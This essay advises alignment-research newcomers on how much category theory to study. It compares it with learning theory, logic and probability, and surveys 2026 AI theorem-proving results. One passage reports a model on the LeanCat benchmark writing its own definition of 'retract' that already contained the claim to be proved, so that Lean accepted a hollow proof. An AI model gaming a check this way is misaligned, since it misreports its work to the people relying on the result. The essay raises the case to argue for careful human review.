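A pure mathematician already knows category theory, so the danger is looking for problems that suit it. In the forum discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, about where mathematicians might go as AI takes over their work, one participant complained that many problems in agent foundations are either too hard or ill-defined, and a working mathematician agreed. The participant's example was counterlogicals, which are claims about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent that reasons about its own program may be able to prove that it won't take some action, yet still need to know what would happen if it did. No consistent structure contains the answer, so somebody has to decide what a reasonable answer would look like before anyone can prove anything. Choosing those requirements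 is a philosophical task, though category theory can help to state them.

Other participants recommended the mathematical side of ARIA's work and Vanessa Kosoy's agenda. One of them had just published a collection of open problems for mathematicians, sorted into eight research agendas, after Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of problems. Reading several agendas and picking one seems a better use of a newcomer's first month than more category theory. Another participant, who enjoys mathematics, thought it was good training for alignment research but wouldn't spend most of the training time on it.

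A functional programmer has already used many of category theory's basic ideas without calling them by name. In Haskell, "map" applies a function to every item in a list. Mapping f and then g gives the same list as mapping "f, then g" in one pass, so lists form a functor. Reversing a list is a natural transformation, because reversing before or after mapping gives the same result. Sorting isn't a natural transformation, because the order can matter. For example, if the list is 1, 2 and the function changes a number's sign, sorting first gives −1, −2, but changing the signs first gives −2, −1.

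Besides the names, category theory would give the programmer some practice with universal properties, but proof and probability are bigger gaps. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, is a good way to learn proof, because a proof in Lean is itself a kind of program. Learning Lean would probably also help with Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity work.

A machine-learning engineer knows linear algebra and calculus but may not have written a proof for years. Learning that backpropagation is a composite of lenses won't change much about their work. Their main advantage is that they can test an idea on a real network within a day, and studying learning theory and causal models makes better use of that than studying category theory. For example, an engineer who has read about causal abstraction can check whether a simpler causal model fits a network they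 have trained.

Engineers can also contribute theorems sooner than they used to. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, report that AI tools now write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. Both study the theory of machine learning, which is the engineer's best alternative to category theory, so their report applies directly. But engineers still have to judge whether a theorem's assumptions hold for their system.

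String diagrams are most worth the effort for statisticians and physicists, who can check each diagram against a calculation they already know how to do. They may not need more than the ten hours it takes to learn the notation, since the statistician Cosma Shalizi has managed without category theory. In *How to Learn Math and Physics*, Baez (2024) puts category theory last in a list of advanced topics. He assumes that readers of the list already know basic mathematics, which takes about four years of full-time work to learn. He wrote the list for people interested in fundamental physics and may not have meant to rank the later topics, but even as a category theorist he didn't tell physicists to start with category theory.

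Logic and game theory will be newer to this group than probability. Physicists study systems, such as gases, that don't prove theorems about themselves, and most of the data that statisticians analyse don't come from someone trying to outwit them.

The philosopher would need much less time to learn to recognize category theory than to use it. Cheng's book assumes no memory of school mathematics. She estimates that the material might fill only 100 pages in the usual style, and the book is longer because she explains more, so its pages go quickly. Thirty hours with it could be enough to follow a categorical argument. To construct one, the philosopher would first have to learn about sets, functions and proofs, and even 200 hours may be too few.

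A philosopher may learn to use the language of category theory without being able to check what they write with it. For example, a functor acts on arrows as well as objects, so the claim that a mind is a functor from situations to actions means nothing until someone says what an arrow between two situations is, even though it sounds precise. Logic and probability are safer places to start, because philosophers already argue about belief, choice and self-reference, and will soon notice if the mathematics gives a strange answer.

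### Studying with a short horizon

In 2024 a person teaching themselves mathematics for alignment research thought five years was almost enough to learn a subfield or two well enough to make original contributions, but dangerous AI might be only a year or two away. They argued that if alignment depends on difficult mathematics, perhaps even on new mathematics, somebody has to learn a lot of it deeply before then. They warned that this argument rested on hunches, and they offered no tested method for learning so fast. They did insist that a student needs both the precise rules and the looser intuitions that mathematicians build up by using them.

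The argument is hardest to act on when nobody can tell from the goal which mathematics it requires. Someone who wants to build a bridge can find out that they need to study forces, but a theorist who wants to align a future AI may not know whether the solution will use logic, geometry or something nobody has invented yet. According to the 2024 argument, that theorist needs to learn a lot of mathematics.

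Category theory has connections with all the candidates, but knowing how two subjects connect is no substitute for knowing either of them, which limits its value as a hedge. Suppose one of eight subjects, including category theory, will turn out to matter, each is equally likely to be the one, and a newcomer has 200 hours. Studying two of them for 100 hours each gives a one in four chance of having picked the right one. Spending 20 hours on each of the eight takes 160 hours, after which the newcomer can probably recognize the one that matters and has 40 hours left to study it.

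Spending 100 hours on category theory leaves 100 hours for the other seven subjects. To cover them as well as before, the newcomer would have to learn each in about 14 hours instead of 20. Category theory might speed up later study by that much, but there isn't much evidence that it does. Cheng found that it helped her understand courses she had already taken.

A short horizon also weakens the case for subjects that take longer to become useful. Suppose learning theory and category theory each take 100 hours of study, and learning theory then saves 10 hours of research time a month. Category theory would save no time in the first year, while the newcomer learns the fields it connects, and 20 hours a month after that.

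| Months of research after the course | Hours saved by learning theory | Hours saved by category theory |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 0 |
| 24 | 240 | 240 |
| 36 | 360 | 480 |
| 60 | 600 | 960 |

A person who expects to have less than two years should therefore choose learning theory. But few people are that sure when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who gives equal chances to one year and five years would save an average of 360 hours with learning theory and 480 with category theory, even though category theory would be worthless to them if they had only one year. If hours saved in the first year count double, because they may be the only ones that matter, the two subjects tie at 480. So a newcomer should rule out slow subjects only if they think powerful AI is very likely to arrive soon, or if they put a lot of extra weight on early work.

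A student who started a slow-to-learn subject in 2024 would have had time to benefit from it, since two years have passed and people are still doing alignment research. But AI has become much better at proving theorems since then, which affects how useful the student's skills are.

### What AI can prove

In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. People gave no mathematical help beyond occasional instructions about priorities, such as which theorem to finish soon. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded when they used a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which.

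That proof followed a known argument, but AI also finds new ones. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published the result on 20 November with 17 million lines of Lean. By then, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already written that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove another theorem, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

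Formal category theory was difficult for AI as recently as 2025. *LeanCat* (Xu, Dai et al., 2025) tested models on 100 theorems about categories, ranging from basic properties of arrows to adjunctions and monads. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 12 with four attempts at each. Eleven of these were among the 20 easiest, and none were among the 40 hardest. Models often reasoned about the elements of objects instead of the arrows between them, so they couldn't use the theorems they needed from Lean's library. When models could search the library and revise failed proofs up to three times, the best score rose to 24, achieved by a different model.

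Much of the difficulty came from how people ran the models. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 up to 50 rounds of feedback from Lean, a notebook for lessons from its failures, and search tools. With these, the model proved 59% of the LeanCat theorems. The average cost across all their benchmarks was $12.60 a problem.

Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so the 59% figure almost certainly understates what AI can do a year later. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources in *AutoformBench*. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved 281. They found little sign that models specialise by field, so humans are unlikely to have a particular advantage in category theory.

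### Whether cheap proofs make deep study worth less

Perhaps newcomers should study less mathematics in depth, because it is now easy to look up and apply a theorem. An AI system can search Lean's main library, Mathlib, and use what it finds. Mathlib held more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in September 2026, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026).

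AI tools weaken one of the best arguments for studying category theory early, that a theorist who hasn't learned what an adjunction is won't notice one. A theorist can now ask a model whether two constructions form an adjunction and have Lean check the proof. Current models also seem able to use a lot of mathematics without looking it up. In a test by Arnal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 proved 204 theorems with the relevant textbook material and 200 without it.

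However, AI tools that make proofs easier also affect the alternatives to category theory. If they reduce the hours saved by knowing learning theory and by knowing category theory in the same proportion, the better choice in the earlier model stays the same. The tools do change how far to take either subject. A theorist still has to know enough to ask a good question and understand the answer, so a first exposure keeps most of its value, but becoming quick at routine proofs is worth much less.

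The opposite conclusion is that conceptual training is now worth more, because people will spend their time choosing definitions and judging formal statements. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis gives an example from his own work. The theorem he considers his second best took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that a theorem like it should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state.

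In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) likewise expects AI to overtake people at proving theorems but thinks precise language and abstraction matter as much as ever. He describes a project to formalize in Lean a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. After almost two years of human work, a company's AI agent finished the proof. Avigad considers the formal proof close to worthless on its own, because nobody doubted the theorem. The team had wanted to understand it better and build a library others could use, but proofs written by AI tend to be long and narrowly focused.

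Judging formal statements is necessary because Lean checks only that a proof establishes a statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, warns that definitions and statements written by AI are more prone to this problem than those written by people. One LeanCat task involved retracts. An object Y is a retract of X if there are arrows from Y to X and back to Y whose composite is the identity on Y. A model wrote its own definition of "retract" that included the fact it was supposed to prove, and Lean accepted the result.

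Software can prevent this trick when experts have fixed the definitions in advance, as they did for AutoformBench. Likewise, Anthropic could use a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib. Alignment theorists have no agreed statement of "this agent obeys its overseer" to compare against, so a person has to read the definitions.

Noticing that an AI's proof is useless often takes no category theory. A theorist might ask an AI prover whether any agent in a Cartesian frame can both control and observe the same thing. The prover could correctly answer yes and give as its example an agent with one option and no possible environments. With no environments, that option leads to no worlds, so all of its outcomes trivially lie inside any given set of worlds and also outside it. The proof is valid but useless, and anyone in the habit of trying the smallest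 cases would catch the problem. A course in logic or proof teaches that habit.

Category theory is more helpful with definitions that depend on irrelevant details. Suppose an AI defines two agents as equivalent when their sets of options are equal. An agent with options called "1" and "2" then differs from one with options called "left" and "right", even if the choices lead to the same worlds. Someone who has learned to ask whether a definition treats isomorphic objects alike will spot the problem immediately. But people can learn to ask this from a first exposure, without a 100-hour course.

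Training in abstraction is also not enough to produce good definitions. Bessis quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze, who cares about definitions more than anything else but says nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. One first has to find a problem where progress depends on a new concept. This is a serious difficulty for newcomers who plan to learn category theory before looking for a problem.

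Choosing definitions may not remain a human job either. In AutoformBench, 73% of Astra's successful solutions introduced new definitions. Arnal and colleagues note that these may not be good enough to reuse, and suggest next testing whether AI can build abstractions that serve several related results. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that machines can help people explore questions but can't decide what matters to us. Whether a definition of obedience captures what people want is partly a question about what matters to us, but to answer it, a theorist needs to understand overseers and AI systems at least as much as category theory.

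AI tools therefore seem to strengthen the case for a short introduction to category theory and weaken the case for a long course. They also make learning to read Lean statements worth most newcomers' time. People who design new formal frameworks may still need the long course, even if AI agents become the main users of the resulting tools, as Safeguarded AI expects.

### A plan in stages

This plan is also a judgement, and it is for newcomers who know some probability and can write a simple proof. Before opening a book on category theory, they should write a dated list of two or three problems they already have, such as a definition that keeps failing or a paper they couldn't follow.

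| Stage | Hours | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First exposure | 20 | The first chapter of Leinster, or parts of Cheng |
| One tool | 30 | The relevant chapters of Fong and Spivak, then one research paper |
| Full course | 100 or more | All of Leinster, then Riehl |

Tom Leinster's *Basic Category Theory* (2014) begins with categories, functors and natural transformations, and suits people who have taken university mathematics. Cheng's book is better for everyone else, and she describes it as filling the gap below textbooks like Leinster's. Her readers should set themselves exercises, perhaps by checking whether a process from their own work is a functor. Baez thinks nobody can learn mathematics from books alone, and recommends doing calculations, explaining things to others and working on your own research topics.

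The problem on the list determines which tool to learn in the second stage. Someone working on cause and effect could learn string diagrams, then redo the smoking example with different numbers. Someone whose simplified model gives vague predictions could learn adjunctions from Fong and Spivak's first chapter, then redo the example of the four coins and the light. Newcomers should do the exercises themselves before asking an AI to check them, since the aim at this stage is to learn to use the tool.

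The full course is for people whose problem still needs more category theory, or who have a place in a group that uses it every day. Those joining Safeguarded AI would then also need to learn double categories.

The stopping rule is to go on to the next stage only if the last one helped with a problem that was already on the list. Finding a mistake in a simplified model by drawing a commuting square would count as help, but describing the model as a functor without learning anything new about it would not. Finding a new problem that suits category theory wouldn't count either, because a keen student can do that with any subject. A newcomer who isn't sure whether a stage helped can try explaining the benefit to a colleague who knows no category theory.

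The rule limits the time spent by people who don't benefit. If 40% of newcomers pass the first test and 30% of those pass the second, the average newcomer spends 20 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.12 × 100 = 44 hours, instead of 150. A pure mathematician can apply the same test without further study, by asking whether the category theory they already know has helped with any alignment problem so far.

Some people will stop too early under this rule, since many students would probably have given up even linear algebra the first time they studied it. Newcomers who stop should keep the list and try again after learning something like causal models, or if natural transformations keep coming up in papers they need to read.

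People who love category theory are more likely to make the opposite mistake and persuade themselves that it helped. The dated list makes that harder. They can still study the subject for pleasure, as long as they don't count those hours as preparation for alignment research.
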